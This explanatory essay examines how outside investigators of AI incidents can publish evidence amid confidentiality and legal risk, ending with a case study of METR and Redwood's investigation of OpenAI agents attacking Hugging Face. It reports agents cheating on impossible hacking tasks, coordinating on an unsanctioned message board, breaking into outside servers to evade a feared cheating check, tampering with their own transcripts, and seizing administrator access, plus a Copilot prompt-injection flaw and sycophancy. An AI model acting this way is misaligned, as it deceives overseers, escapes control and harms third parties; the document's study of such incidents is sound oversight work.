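# Publishing the evidence from outside investigations of AI incidents: scientific norms, confidentiality and legal risk

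## What investigators collect, and why its release is disputed

In an outside investigation of an AI incident, people who do not work for the AI company examine and report on something that one of its systems did. They may read the company's private records, run tests and question its staff. They publish their findings and some of the evidence, but rarely all of it. How much they can and should publish is disputed, because the records that would let another scientist check the findings may also contain the company's commercial secrets or its users' private messages.

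*Name it to tame it*, published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, gives a widely used definition of an AI incident. It defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm. That harm can be injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of certain legal protections, or damage to property, communities or the environment. If the harm is only potential, the OECD calls the event an AI hazard.

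Writers on the subject do not always keep to that distinction. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) call a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, an incident, although according to the public account, researchers found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft, which then fixed it. Under the OECD's wording, that looks more like a hazard. The difference matters little for evidence, since near misses leave the same kinds of records as disasters.

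### The evidence and who holds it

Many of the hardest cases involve AI agents, systems that pursue a goal in a loop, choose their own next step and use tools such as a web browser or a command line. Agents produce long records of their work. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) defines a "log" as any record generated by using an AI system: the instructions and messages that go in, the answers and tool commands that come out, whatever a website or program sends back, and details such as timestamps and error codes. A transcript puts the records of one agent's run in order and contains the agent's instructions, reasoning, actions and the results it received.

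Investigators often want the model's reasoning most. Many current models write text while they reason, before they act or answer, and researchers call this text the chain of thought. It can be surprisingly direct. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI evaluation in which an agent wrote in its chain of thought that it planned to cheat by skipping the tests of its code. They also warn that the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action, which limits its value as evidence of why a model acted.

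Server logs record activity on the machines an agent accessed, such as which account signed in, which files were transferred out, and when. The AI company has the logs for its own machines. If the agent got into another organisation's machines, that organisation has its own logs, which may be the only record of the event that the AI company did not handle. Users also have a little evidence, such as the permissions they gave the agent and their own software settings.

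To test an explanation, investigators may want to rerun the event, which requires the same version of the model, with the same settings and surrounding software. Access to a model ranges from sending it questions and reading the replies to inspecting its weights, the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. Companies that do not release their models' weights decide how much access investigators get.

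To explain why a model was disposed to act as it did, investigators need its training records, including the data, the feedback from human raters, and the list of changes between versions. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. According to Ezell and colleagues, the company hypothesized that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had combined to cause the problem. An outsider without the list of changes would have been unlikely to reach that hypothesis.

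Investigators interview staff to learn what nobody wrote down or what the documents leave unclear, such as how a dataset was assembled or who decided to let a test continue. They use internal risk assessments, meeting notes and decision logs for a similar purpose.

An investigation can draw on several of these sources and still lack important evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on about 1,300 transcripts, more than 70,000 messages and files that agents posted, and conversations with nine researchers. However, the investigators could not query the main model.

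The company that built the model or the company that deployed it holds nearly all of this material, apart from the victim's logs and the user's settings. Few rules oblige either company to show it to outsiders, who usually see it only with consent. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents, but the reports go to authorities. Public incident databases rely on news stories and voluntary submissions, and Ezell and colleagues found that these databases lack the activity logs and system details that would identify a cause.

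Outside evaluators of AI models work under the same constraint. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user. Those who got more typically got it under individually negotiated, confidential access agreements, which are contracts that set what investigators may see, ask and publish. Developers could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Several of the paper's authors belong to organisations that carry out such evaluations, including METR, so they know these agreements first-hand but also have an interest in better terms.

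Even with consent, an investigator who arrives late may find no transcript, because companies delete logs, partly to save storage and partly to protect users. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic in 2025 kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it detected a violation of its usage policies, while some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the company stored nothing by default.

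### Access, disclosure and independence

Access, disclosure and independence are separate matters in an outside investigation. Access is what the investigators see, disclosure is what the public sees, and independence, in the sense that bears on a published report, is who decides its wording. Reports on AI incidents often carry the word "independent", and readers may take it to mean that the investigators saw everything or that the company had no say in what they published. The word can also cover money and personal ties. Brundage and colleagues want auditors with no direct financial stake in the company and no heavy reliance on any one client for revenue. An investigator could meet both conditions and still sign a contract that lets the company edit the conclusions.

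In a hypothetical case, an agent built by a company called Larch deletes the appointment records of a chain of clinics. Larch invites two university researchers to investigate, gives them every transcript and lets them question anyone they like. Under the access agreement, Larch may remove any non-public fact from their report, and it removes all the transcripts, the number of agents and the name of the model. It may not alter their judgement that its safeguards were inadequate, which appears as they wrote it. The researchers have excellent access and control the wording of their judgement, but they can publish little of the evidence behind it.

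Now suppose Larch had picked twelve transcripts, shown the researchers only those, posted all twelve on its website, and had its lawyers rewrite the report's conclusions. The public would see every transcript the researchers saw, but would have much less reason to believe the report.

For METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and review non-public evidence. Each company received a private report and could then approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed. According to METR's own summary, preserved in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies "had no editorial control". The separation is probably less clean in practice. Investigators who may not mention a fact will find it hard to word a conclusion that rests on it, so control over disclosure gives a company some influence over the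 argument even if it doesn't edit the text.

### The grounds for withholding

Redaction means removing information from a report before publication, whether the company or the investigator decides to do so. Four reasons for it are common.

The law protects information as a trade secret if it has commercial value because it is secret and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Proprietary training data and internal tools are natural candidates. Transcripts are harder to classify because one may reveal little, but a competitor could plausibly learn from a thousand of them something about how the company trains and instructs its models. A company that shares its records without a confidentiality agreement could weaken its claim to protection by failing to take reasonable steps, which helps explain why companies want an agreement before they show anything to anyone.

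Security-sensitive detail is information that would help someone repeat an attack, bypass a safeguard or build a weapon. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, a government body, has argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about their purpose and methods but practise "selective disclosure". According to a summary by AISI, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, this means withholding sensitive material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, datasets for cyber tests, and insights into how to defeat a model's safeguards. One reason is to prevent misuse. Another is to avoid contamination, in which published test material ends up in the training data of later models and makes their scores less meaningful. The Canadian institute was writing about planned evaluations. The risk of misuse can be more immediate after an incident, because the record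 may describe a weakness that nobody has fixed yet.

Some of the information investigators collect concerns users or third parties who have not agreed to its publication. A log may contain a user's prompt, a customer's files or the name of a company whose server an agent entered. Privacy law and the AI company's promises to its customers restrict the release of some of this information. This objection to publication is often the easiest to meet, because names can usually be removed without weakening the finding. Ezell and colleagues recommend that incident reports include redacted logs, or at least the parts that reveal nothing about users.

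Litigation is another ground for withholding evidence, because a person harmed by an incident may sue, and a frank report on its causes could help prove the case. Ezell and colleagues observe that uncertainty about liability can discourage organisations from documenting incidents fully, let alone sharing what they find. Companies in the United States sometimes try to shield an investigator's report through privilege, which protects lawyer-client communications, or through work-product protection, which covers material prepared because of expected litigation. Investigators also face legal risk, because an access agreement can make them liable for what they reveal.

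Withholding information for security protects the public, if the claim is sound, and withholding names protects bystanders. Withholding information because of trade secrecy or fear of litigation mainly protects the company. Readers who find a gap in a report usually cannot tell which of these grounds explains it, and they cannot rule out embarrassment, which is not a legitimate ground. An access agreement may let the company remove more than all four grounds together would justify, if it allows the company to remove any non-public information without giving a reason.

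Investigators can partly disclose a record by paraphrasing a passage, giving totals instead of individual entries, or stating that something has been left out and roughly what it concerned. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors publish summarised or redacted reports and give the full text to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. This would let more people check the work, though not the public.

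### What a reader has to take on trust

The Copilot flaw illustrates what outsiders cannot learn when the evidence stays private. An email with hidden instructions could lead the assistant to reveal confidential data. Public notices described the flaw but left out the details that would show how and why the assistant complied. Without those details, Ezell and colleagues could not determine whether the assistant had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from a user's real request or had recognised them and obeyed anyway. These faults may need different repairs. The researchers wrote that to judge whether Microsoft's repair was adequate, investigators would need the activity logs, the model's reasoning and the record of changes to its defences.

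A reader without such material has to trust the company, the investigators or both. The company has an obvious motive to withhold relevant material, and Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework". Investigators may not report candidly, because they depend on the company's goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. Even honest investigators can misread a large body of evidence, and they may not have read all of it themselves. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reported that METR and Redwood relied heavily on AI agents to get through their evidence.

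Financial auditing already relies on this kind of trust. Auditors read confidential accounts and publish an opinion, and investors act on it without seeing the accounts. Brundage and colleagues take this as proof that outsiders can review highly sensitive information and still say something useful in public. They also cite Enron and Wirecard, whose collapses exposed catastrophic failures of auditing. Financial auditors' opinions are backed by common standards and, in the United States, by an oversight board that inspects audits. AI investigators have no equivalent yet, which strengthens the case for letting readers see more of the evidence.

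Publication lets readers check how the investigators interpreted the data they received, but not what data they never received, as the twelve transcripts from Larch illustrate. The report therefore also has to explain how the company selected the data and whether the investigators could ask for more. Because access is mostly voluntary, pressure for disclosure can also reduce it. A company that expects its transcripts to be published may hand over fewer of them or decide not to invite investigators at all.

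## What scientific norms ask for, and how science shares data it cannot publish

Science has long faced a similar problem. Its norms favour showing the evidence, but much good research uses data that nobody may publish, such as patients' records.

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of scientific norms in a 1942 essay, and two of them concern evidence. Under the norm he called "communism", now usually called communalism, findings belong to the scientific community. Scientists earn recognition for their discoveries but do not own them, and keeping them secret breaks the norm. Under organised scepticism, scientists withhold judgement on a claim, whoever makes it, until they have examined the evidence. Merton was writing about findings, and it isn't obvious that communal ownership extends to the raw data behind them. An investigator who publishes a conclusion but withholds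 the transcripts has arguably satisfied the first norm, while leaving other scientists very little evidence to examine under the second.

The Transparency and Openness Promotion (TOP) Guidelines turn these general norms into policies that a journal or funder can adopt. They date from 2015, and more than 5,000 journals and organisations have signed up in support. *TOP 2025* (Grant, Corker and colleagues, 2026) explains the current version, which took effect in 2025 and aims to make empirical claims easier to verify. This version covers seven practices, from registering a study to sharing its data and analysis code, and a policy can set one of three requirements for each. For data, "Disclosed" means the researchers state whether the data are available and, if so, where. "Shared and Cited" means they cite data in a trusted repository. "Certified" means someone independent has also confirmed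 that the deposit follows good practice.

"Disclosed" is a very low standard, which an incident report would meet by stating that its transcripts are unavailable. Grant and colleagues also want policies to allow exceptions for legal and proprietary concerns, among others, so investigators bound by a confidentiality agreement could withhold data without breaching the guidelines. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the full set of guidelines applies most directly to quantitative studies and others that test general hypotheses, whereas an incident investigation mostly tries to establish what happened in one case.

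### Reproducing, replicating and auditing

Suppose investigators at Larch, the hypothetical company whose agent deleted a clinic chain's appointments, read 200 transcripts of the agent's runs and report that it ignored a warning in 40.

To reproduce that result, a second team would take the same 200 transcripts, apply the same counting rules and see whether it also got 40. TOP's term for this is computational reproducibility. The second team needs the data and the exact procedure. A match would show only that the first team had followed its own procedure correctly. The transcripts could still be unrepresentative, or the definition of "ignored" could be poor.

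To replicate the finding, the second team would run the agent again on similar tasks and see how often it ignored a warning. The team would need the model, which Larch may have withdrawn or never released, but not the original transcripts. A replication can also fail without refuting the report, since an agent that behaves well in 200 new runs may still have deleted the appointments in March.

In an audit, someone with access to the transcripts checks the report's claim against them and announces the result. Readers get a second opinion, but they cannot check it themselves. TOP's "Certified" category relies on the same kind of trust, as does its check for selective reporting, in which an independent party compares the published results with the plans the researchers wrote beforehand. Investigators cannot register an investigation before the incident, but they could write down their questions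 and counting rules before they open the logs.

Reasonable analysts can disagree even when they have the same data. Grant and colleagues describe a study of whether fertility affects women's religious and political attitudes, whose conclusions varied substantially with choices such as which participants to exclude. Transcripts seem at least as open to interpretation, because someone has to decide whether a sentence in an agent's chain of thought expresses a plan or only mentions a possibility. One remedy is to have several independent teams analyze the same data and compare their answers, but the data's owner has to give every team access.

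METR has published its view of what an evaluator owes its readers. In August 2025 it had just run a randomised trial in which experienced software developers worked more slowly when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had sped them up. METR (2025) considered playing down the slowdown and leading with the developers' misjudgement, for which it had stronger evidence. It decided to state the slowdown clearly because it was a real result, and partly because emphasising only the lesson METR believed in would mislead people if its beliefs about AI were wrong. Whether it is writing one sentence or a full paper, METR tries to give the most accurate description it can, to convince an informed and sceptical reader, and to avoid sacrificing understanding for clicks.

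Those principles concern wording, and METR did not add a commitment to release the underlying data. It wrote that, as an independent non-profit, it was free to publish important results without intellectual-property constraints. That was plausible for a trial METR ran itself, but it is less true of work such as METR's Frontier Risk Report, for which the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed.

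### Promises to share data

Many journals require a data availability statement, in which authors explain where readers can find the data. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors requires reports of clinical trials to include a sharing statement but does not require authors to share the data. PLOS ONE has gone further since March 2014 and requires authors to share the data behind their results, preferably in a repository. *Data sharing in PLOS ONE* (Federer, Belter and colleagues, 2018) analysed the statements in 47,593 papers from roughly the first two years of that policy. Only about 20% pointed to a repository. Authors more often stated that the data were in the paper or its supplementary files.

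Other authors offer to send the data to anyone who asks. *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement* (Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak, 2022) tested those offers. It covered all 3,556 articles that 333 open-access BioMed Central journals published in January 2019. Of these, 3,416 had a data availability statement, and the most common kind (42%) offered the data on reasonable request. The researchers requested the data for the 1,792 articles whose statements indicated a willingness to share. Only 254 authors (14%) replied, and 122 (6.8%) supplied the data.

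Some of the majority who did not reply may have ignored the message because it came from people studying data sharing rather than from a colleague with a scientific question. Later studies in narrower fields got more data. Hussey's *Data is not available upon request* (2025) sought data for 52 psychology articles that used the same test of implicit attitudes. It obtained data for 27% of them, and for 17% of those that promised data on request. *Data sharing in stepped-wedge cluster randomized trials* (2026) obtained data for 35% of 217 trials in which groups such as hospitals switch to a new treatment one after another. The rate was 34% both for trials that promised data on request and for those with no clear statement on data sharing.

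Requiring a data-sharing statement doesn't seem to help much either. *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* compares 65 trials from before the medical editors' policy with 65 from after it, and the researchers could get data for two in each group. Five of the later trials offered data on request by email, but the researchers followed the stated procedure and couldn't reach any of the five teams.

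Someone who requests data and gets no answer has little recourse. Meta-Research Center's *Promised Data Unavailable?* describes a request that went unanswered for almost six months. The requesters then complained to the journal, *JAMA Psychiatry*, which replied that it encourages sharing but does not require it. David Moher of the University of Toronto, who co-wrote *TOP 2025*, argued in Times Higher Education's *Tackle ‘weak’ enforcement of data sharing rules, journals told* (2026) that journals should stop accepting promises to share data on request and should check access to the data before they accept a paper.

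When authors release their data, others can usually reproduce their results. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded the SCORE programme, which examined 600 quantitative papers from the social and behavioural sciences. According to University of Stirling's *Landmark study shows data sharing key to reproducibility*, data were available for only 24% of the papers, but analysts who could attempt a reproduction usually succeeded.

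Readers would therefore have little reason to rely on an incident report's offer to share transcripts on request. They might have even less reason to rely on it than on a scientist's promise to share data, because the investigators may not own the transcripts and the company may delete them on a set schedule. Depositing a copy with a third party on the day of publication would be much more reliable.

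### Controlled access to clinical-trial data

Medical researchers have a working system for sharing useful data that are too private to publish. Under controlled access, approved researchers may analyse the data, which remain unpublished. Vivli, an American non-profit, runs a platform on which drug companies and other sponsors offer this access to the records of individual trial participants.

Applicants submit a research proposal, a statistical analysis plan and a publication plan. They declare their funding and conflicts of interest, and their team must include a qualified statistician. Vivli checks the form, the organisation that contributed the data checks whether it can meet the request, and an independent panel or scientific committee judges the proposal's merits. Some studies skip one of these steps.

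The contributor's role in the review is a potential weakness, since a company might prefer not to help its critics. Pfizer, one of the contributors, deals with this by sending any request it rejects on scientific merit to an independent panel, which makes the final decision. Vivli also discloses which requests reviewers turn down and why.

After approval, the researchers' institution signs a data use agreement whose terms Vivli will not negotiate. The researchers may run only the analysis in their approved plan and may not try to identify any patient. The contributor anonymises the data if it has not already done so. Some contributors let researchers download the data. Otherwise, the researchers work in a secure research environment, a remote workspace with statistical software and no internet connection.

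Patient records cannot leave that workspace. If the researchers want to take out a table or graph, it first goes through an automated check for anything that could expose a participant. Reviewers then consider whether someone could identify a patient from the output alone or by combining it with other information.

Under the agreement from Vivli (2025), researchers send a paper to Vivli at least 30 days before they submit it, and Vivli passes it to the contributors. The contributors may comment on its accuracy and ask for the removal of their confidential information, which can include study protocols, know-how and business plans. The researchers may ignore the comments but must make the deletions. If the institution materially breaches the agreement, it must cover the resulting losses of Vivli and the contributors, so controlled access does not free researchers from legal risk.

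The agreement also requires researchers to make reasonable efforts to publish their results in a peer-reviewed journal. If they decide not to publish, Vivli posts the results itself. Researchers must tell Vivli within 24 hours if they learn anything that might change the assessment of a product's risks, and the contributor may make that information public before the paper appears. An agreement for incident investigators could include both provisions.

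Ordinary readers of the paper still cannot see patient records, but a qualified sceptic can apply for the same data instead of relying on an author to answer an email. Vivli's *How to Access Data for Analysis and Publication Process* (2026) warns that adding a study to an approved project can take two to five months. That delay is acceptable for a reanalysis of an old trial but slow for an incident whose cause may still be present in a deployed model.

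Controlled access already exists for some technology companies' data. SOMAR, a social-media archive at the University of Michigan, offers data from a study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Approved researchers can use the data only inside a virtual enclave. Agents' transcripts would pose additional problems. Free text is harder to anonymise than a table of blood pressures because names and secrets can appear anywhere in it. Some of the people best qualified to reanalyse the transcripts also work for competitors.

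### Anthropic's pilot with conversation data

In *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (August 2026), Anthropic describes a pilot in which research groups at Stanford and Oxford, along with METR, designed their own studies of how people use Claude, the company's AI model. The pilot gave these outside researchers less direct access to the data than Vivli does. Anthropic believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's usage data.

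Each team wrote a set of questions, such as what kind of guidance the user wanted. Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations per team. Software then grouped similar answers and dropped any group with too few conversations or accounts, and Claude wrote a short description of each remaining group. The teams received the descriptions and the counts. The conversations stayed on Anthropic's servers, and no outside researcher read any of them.

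Before the real run, the teams tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with AI, where they could compare Claude's answers with the original text. Anthropic's legal and privacy staff reviewed the final questions. After the run, employees read every group description before passing it on, and removed or altered some that explained how users had got around Claude's safeguards.

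Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that these redactions affected 1.9% of the groups for Stanford, 3.33% for Oxford and 1.8% for METR, and never more than 4.3% of the conversations. Anthropic told the teams its reason each time. However, the Oxford figure leaves out one question whose entire output Anthropic withheld because it suspected that bad wording had produced misleading descriptions. This may well have been the right decision, but it removed a whole line of inquiry from the study, and the percentages hardly reflect that loss.

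The contracts let Anthropic review the teams' papers on only four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people violate its usage policies, its own confidential information, and the accuracy of the research. The teams were otherwise free to publish their findings, including any that were inconvenient for the company. Anthropic says it asked for some corrections to descriptions of its tool's methods.

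These limits are better for researchers than a general right to remove anything that is not public. But "confidential information" can cover a lot, and Anthropic does not explain whether a team could refuse a correction on grounds of accuracy, as Vivli's users can. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team also had the final say on which data to share. The only account so far of how this worked in practice comes from Anthropic.

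The company also released the exact outputs the teams received, so anyone can now check a team's interpretation against the same descriptions and counts. Nobody outside the company can check how Claude turned the conversations into categories. Such a check would be useful because Anthropic warns that the descriptions tend to overstate harms and that two runs on the same data produce different groups. An earlier validation found that about 3% of conversations did not clearly match their group's description, but it tested only questions about a conversation's topic. Questions about Claude's behaviour or the user's emotions have had no such test.

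The privacy protections worked better. Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users from the outputs. The team identified no one, though it linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project.

For incident investigations, the pilot's contract is a more useful example than its method. The tool drops small groups to protect users, so it could omit an incident in which one agent did something no other agent did. The pilot also excluded data from business customers and from developers who use Claude through its programming interface. When an incident happens during a company's internal test, there may be few user messages to protect, which would make the strongest argument for withholding the raw text much weaker.

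### Degrees of release

Investigators have many options between publishing everything and publishing only their conclusions. The table lists them roughly in order of how much a reader can check.

| Release | What a reader can check |
|---|---|
| Conclusions alone | Whether they are consistent with each other and with what is already public |
| Conclusions, methods and totals | Whether the method was sensible and the totals support the conclusions |
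| Selected excerpts | Whether the investigators interpreted those passages fairly, but not whether the passages are typical |
| A hash of the sealed dataset | Nothing at first; later, whether a dataset is the one the investigators sealed |
| An outside reviewer's verdict on the full evidence | Whether a second person with access agreed |
| Controlled access | Whether other approved researchers get the same result from the same data |
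| The whole dataset with redactions | Everything except what depends on the missing passages |
| Open data and analysis code | The whole analysis, including alternatives that the investigators did not try |

The order is not strict. Ten complete transcripts may be more informative than a thousand with every important line redacted. *TOP 2025* dropped its ranked levels partly because they had implied that a stricter requirement was always better. Investigators can also combine kinds of release, as METR and Redwood did when they published thirty excerpts of agents' reasoning from the Hugging Face attack alongside their conclusions and totals. Even open data leave out whatever the company never handed over, as with Larch's twelve transcripts.

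A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a public formula computes from a file. SHA-256, a common formula, turns the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" into 64 characters beginning with d7a8fbb3. Adding a full stop to the end of the sentence changes the hash to one beginning with ef537f25. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files that share one. It is also infeasible to recover a long, unpredictable file from its hash.

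Suppose Larch gives its investigators 400 transcripts in a single file. They compute the file's hash and print it in their report on 1 April, but publish none of the transcripts. Two years later, Larch lets a second team examine the file. The second team computes the hash again, and it matches the one in the report. Changing even one character would have changed the hash, so the team knows that Larch has not altered the file since 1 April.

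The match does not show that the file was complete or genuine when the investigators received it. Larch could have removed fifty transcripts or rewritten the embarrassing ones beforehand, and the altered file would still match its hash. The match also doesn't show that the investigators interpreted the transcripts correctly, or even read them. And it gives nobody a right to see the file. If Larch refuses access or deletes its only copy, readers have nothing to compare with the hash in the report.

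A mismatch can be innocent, because removing a patient's name or saving the file in another format also changes the hash. Investigators can limit this problem by hashing each transcript separately and publishing all 400 hashes. Larch could then release ten unredacted transcripts, and anyone could verify those ten without seeing the rest. If a sealed file is short or predictable, an outsider may be able to guess its contents. For example, if it contained only the name of the model, they could hash every plausible name until one matched. Investigators should therefore add a long random string to such a file before hashing it and keep that string secret until the file is opened.

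## The METR and Redwood investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that each give an agent software with a known vulnerability. The agent has to exploit that vulnerability and retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag, as proof. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, though they meant all of them to be exploitable.

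OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that it meant to work in isolation. According to METR, agents with impossible tasks often looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed other agents' activity in an internal system they all used. About 1,200 agents came to use that system as a message board. On 11 July, agents on the board broke into Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 took part in the attack. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

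The outside investigators found that most of the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn more about an automated scorer, which they believed would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. OpenAI had never switched on such a check. The agents already had a way to work out the flag for any task, but The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, written a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, reported that they had broken in to steal solutions to the test. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* admitted that its columnist had been repeating that explanation since July.

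### Three researchers and seven questions

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, who worked under contract to METR. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and started that evening. METR took no fee, as is its standard policy, but it accepted free credits for running OpenAI's models and used about $400,000 worth in six days. The credits were used for analysis and could not serve as income, but they made the investigators dependent on OpenAI for tools as well as evidence.

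The agreement listed seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend them for release?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they take steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the design of ExploitGym contribute to their behaviour?

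OpenAI asked for the last question. The other six closely resemble questions in a proposal that METR had published on 28 July for investigating such incidents, but the investigators could not examine three topics from that proposal: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour and what might correct it. METR's proposal was for investigations into root causes, but under the agreement the three researchers could establish only what the agents did and what reasons they wrote down, not why OpenAI had ended up with agents that behaved this way.

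The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and repairs.

OpenAI also set the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July. According to OpenAI, 26 June was when a model first gained administrator access to the system that later housed the message board. The last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July. The investigators' remit did not include checking whether a model had gained this access before 26 June. Almost all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later, so in practice they studied one week.

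Important events happened before and after that week. Agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. According to OpenAI's own report, quoted by Platformer, agents gained full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters between 13 and 19 July.

### Three visits

OpenAI had planned one two-day visit. When the researchers arrived, OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts it had selected and a reconstructed set of about 150,000 message board entries. They asked for more, and OpenAI provided about 200 more selected transcripts and, late on the final day, the whole board. The board had about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. In their first draft, the researchers wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how OpenAI had assembled the data or how much was missing.

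On 3 August the investigators sent OpenAI a proposal for a broader set of data. They also offered to go ahead without it, provided their report described the gap. OpenAI chose that option because reconstructing everything would have taken much longer, and it invited them back for 5 and 6 August. On that visit they learned that OpenAI had found the transcripts, by then about 285, by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain.

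That method could easily miss agents whose part in the attack left no such signs, so the researchers tested it. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the researchers could find the author of only three. OpenAI later searched harder and found six. OpenAI then repeated the test on about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, traced 25% of them, and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

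After two visits, the investigators had nearly all of the messages but less than a third of the transcripts that would explain them. OpenAI deserves some credit for arranging a third visit, on 15 and 16 August, after its own calculation confirmed that its data were inadequate. It supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it selected with one simple text search for agents that had used the board. Some were already in the earlier set, so the total came to about 1,300.

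The larger set changed the findings. The researchers did not learn until the third visit that agents had altered some of the transcripts, and they could not reconstruct how hundreds of agents had divided up their work until then. Cotra told The New York Times, in an article that The Indian Express republished, that the team's view of the incident had "changed in big ways" over the six days.

The investigators could question OpenAI's researchers but could not query the model behind most of the attack. About 95% of the attacking agents were instances of an unreleased research model, which OpenAI calls a "highly-persistent internal model", and the rest were instances of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI told the investigators that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and that its own researchers could not use it either. As a result, nobody could rerun the event to see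 how often the behaviour would recur or which conditions it needed.

### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR and Redwood could describe the scope and terms of their work in general. Without this agreement, readers would not know about the missing topics, the choice of dates or the inadequate first set of transcripts.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, for any reason. This was a much broader right than the one Anthropic kept in its pilot with conversation data.

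When OpenAI removed something, it and the investigators tried to agree on wording that would tell readers about the gap. A redaction statement on the first page covers cases where they failed to agree. In it, the investigators write that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". If OpenAI had insisted on deleting an important fact and hiding the deletion, the investigators could not honestly have included that sentence, and readers could have taken its absence as a warning.

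The statement is useful, but the investigators promise only that nothing they consider important to their conclusions is missing. If a transcript had contained evidence that OpenAI's safeguards were weak, OpenAI could have removed that passage without making the statement false, because the strength of the safeguards was out of scope.

Even this much protection is not standard. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes another review at OpenAI by METR and Redwood, which ran from 21 July to 11 August, overlapping with the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI received a 61-page report on its system for monitoring agents, while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from it, and the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions. The three organisations thus worked under two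 sets of terms that summer, and those for the Hugging Face report were clearly better for readers.

The table lists the main removals that the Hugging Face report acknowledges.

| Material removed | What readers have instead | Ground given |
|---|---|---|
| All but thirty of more than 100 raw excerpts from agents' reasoning | Paraphrases of some of them | Intellectual property |
| Some figures on the size of the data | A description of the transcripts as extremely long | Intellectual property |
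| Part of some agents' names | A substitute word in square brackets | Intellectual property |
| Some context on how OpenAI trained and used the research model | A note marking the gap | Intellectual property |
| Parts of the method for handling activity lost when agents' working environments reset | The resulting estimate | Intellectual property |
| Names of some outside services | A note that some search terms are missing | Nobody had publicly linked these services to the incident |

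OpenAI's reason for restricting what was published was almost always intellectual property, a broad category that includes trade secrets. That is easy to believe for the training of an unreleased model, but the limit of thirty excerpts is harder to assess. The investigators chose which thirty to print, so OpenAI does not seem to have objected to particular passages. A limit on the number makes sense if competitors can learn more from each additional excerpt. However, OpenAI decided how many were too many, and readers cannot tell whether sixty would have harmed it.

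The public report puts paraphrases in curly brackets, and within them it puts angle brackets around any part whose meaning the investigators were unsure of. This is good practice because readers can always tell the agent's words from a researcher's. But the brackets can't restore what a paraphrase loses. The agents wrote in a clipped private jargon, and one of them reacted to evidence of a security breach with "We can notify? No user. Avoid use secrets." Specialists might disagree about what that means, and a smooth paraphrase would hide the ambiguity from readers. The investigators left out one excerpt entirely because they understood it so poorly that a paraphrase would have given a false impression of precision.

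OpenAI also commented on matters other than secrecy, and the investigators changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response. They marked the redactions in the published text but not these other changes, so readers cannot tell which conclusions once had a different emphasis. The investigators sent OpenAI six drafts between 1 and 21 August, and OpenAI returned its last redactions and edits on 24 August. The report came out two days later, at the same time as OpenAI's own, which the investigators had not seen.

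### Checking the numbers

Readers can check some of the report's arithmetic without the transcripts or the full set of messages. The counts for the seven categories of board entries add up to the reported total of 1,200,597. The investigators found clear evidence of tampering in at least 96 transcripts, which is 7.4% of 1,300 and matches their figure of roughly 7%.

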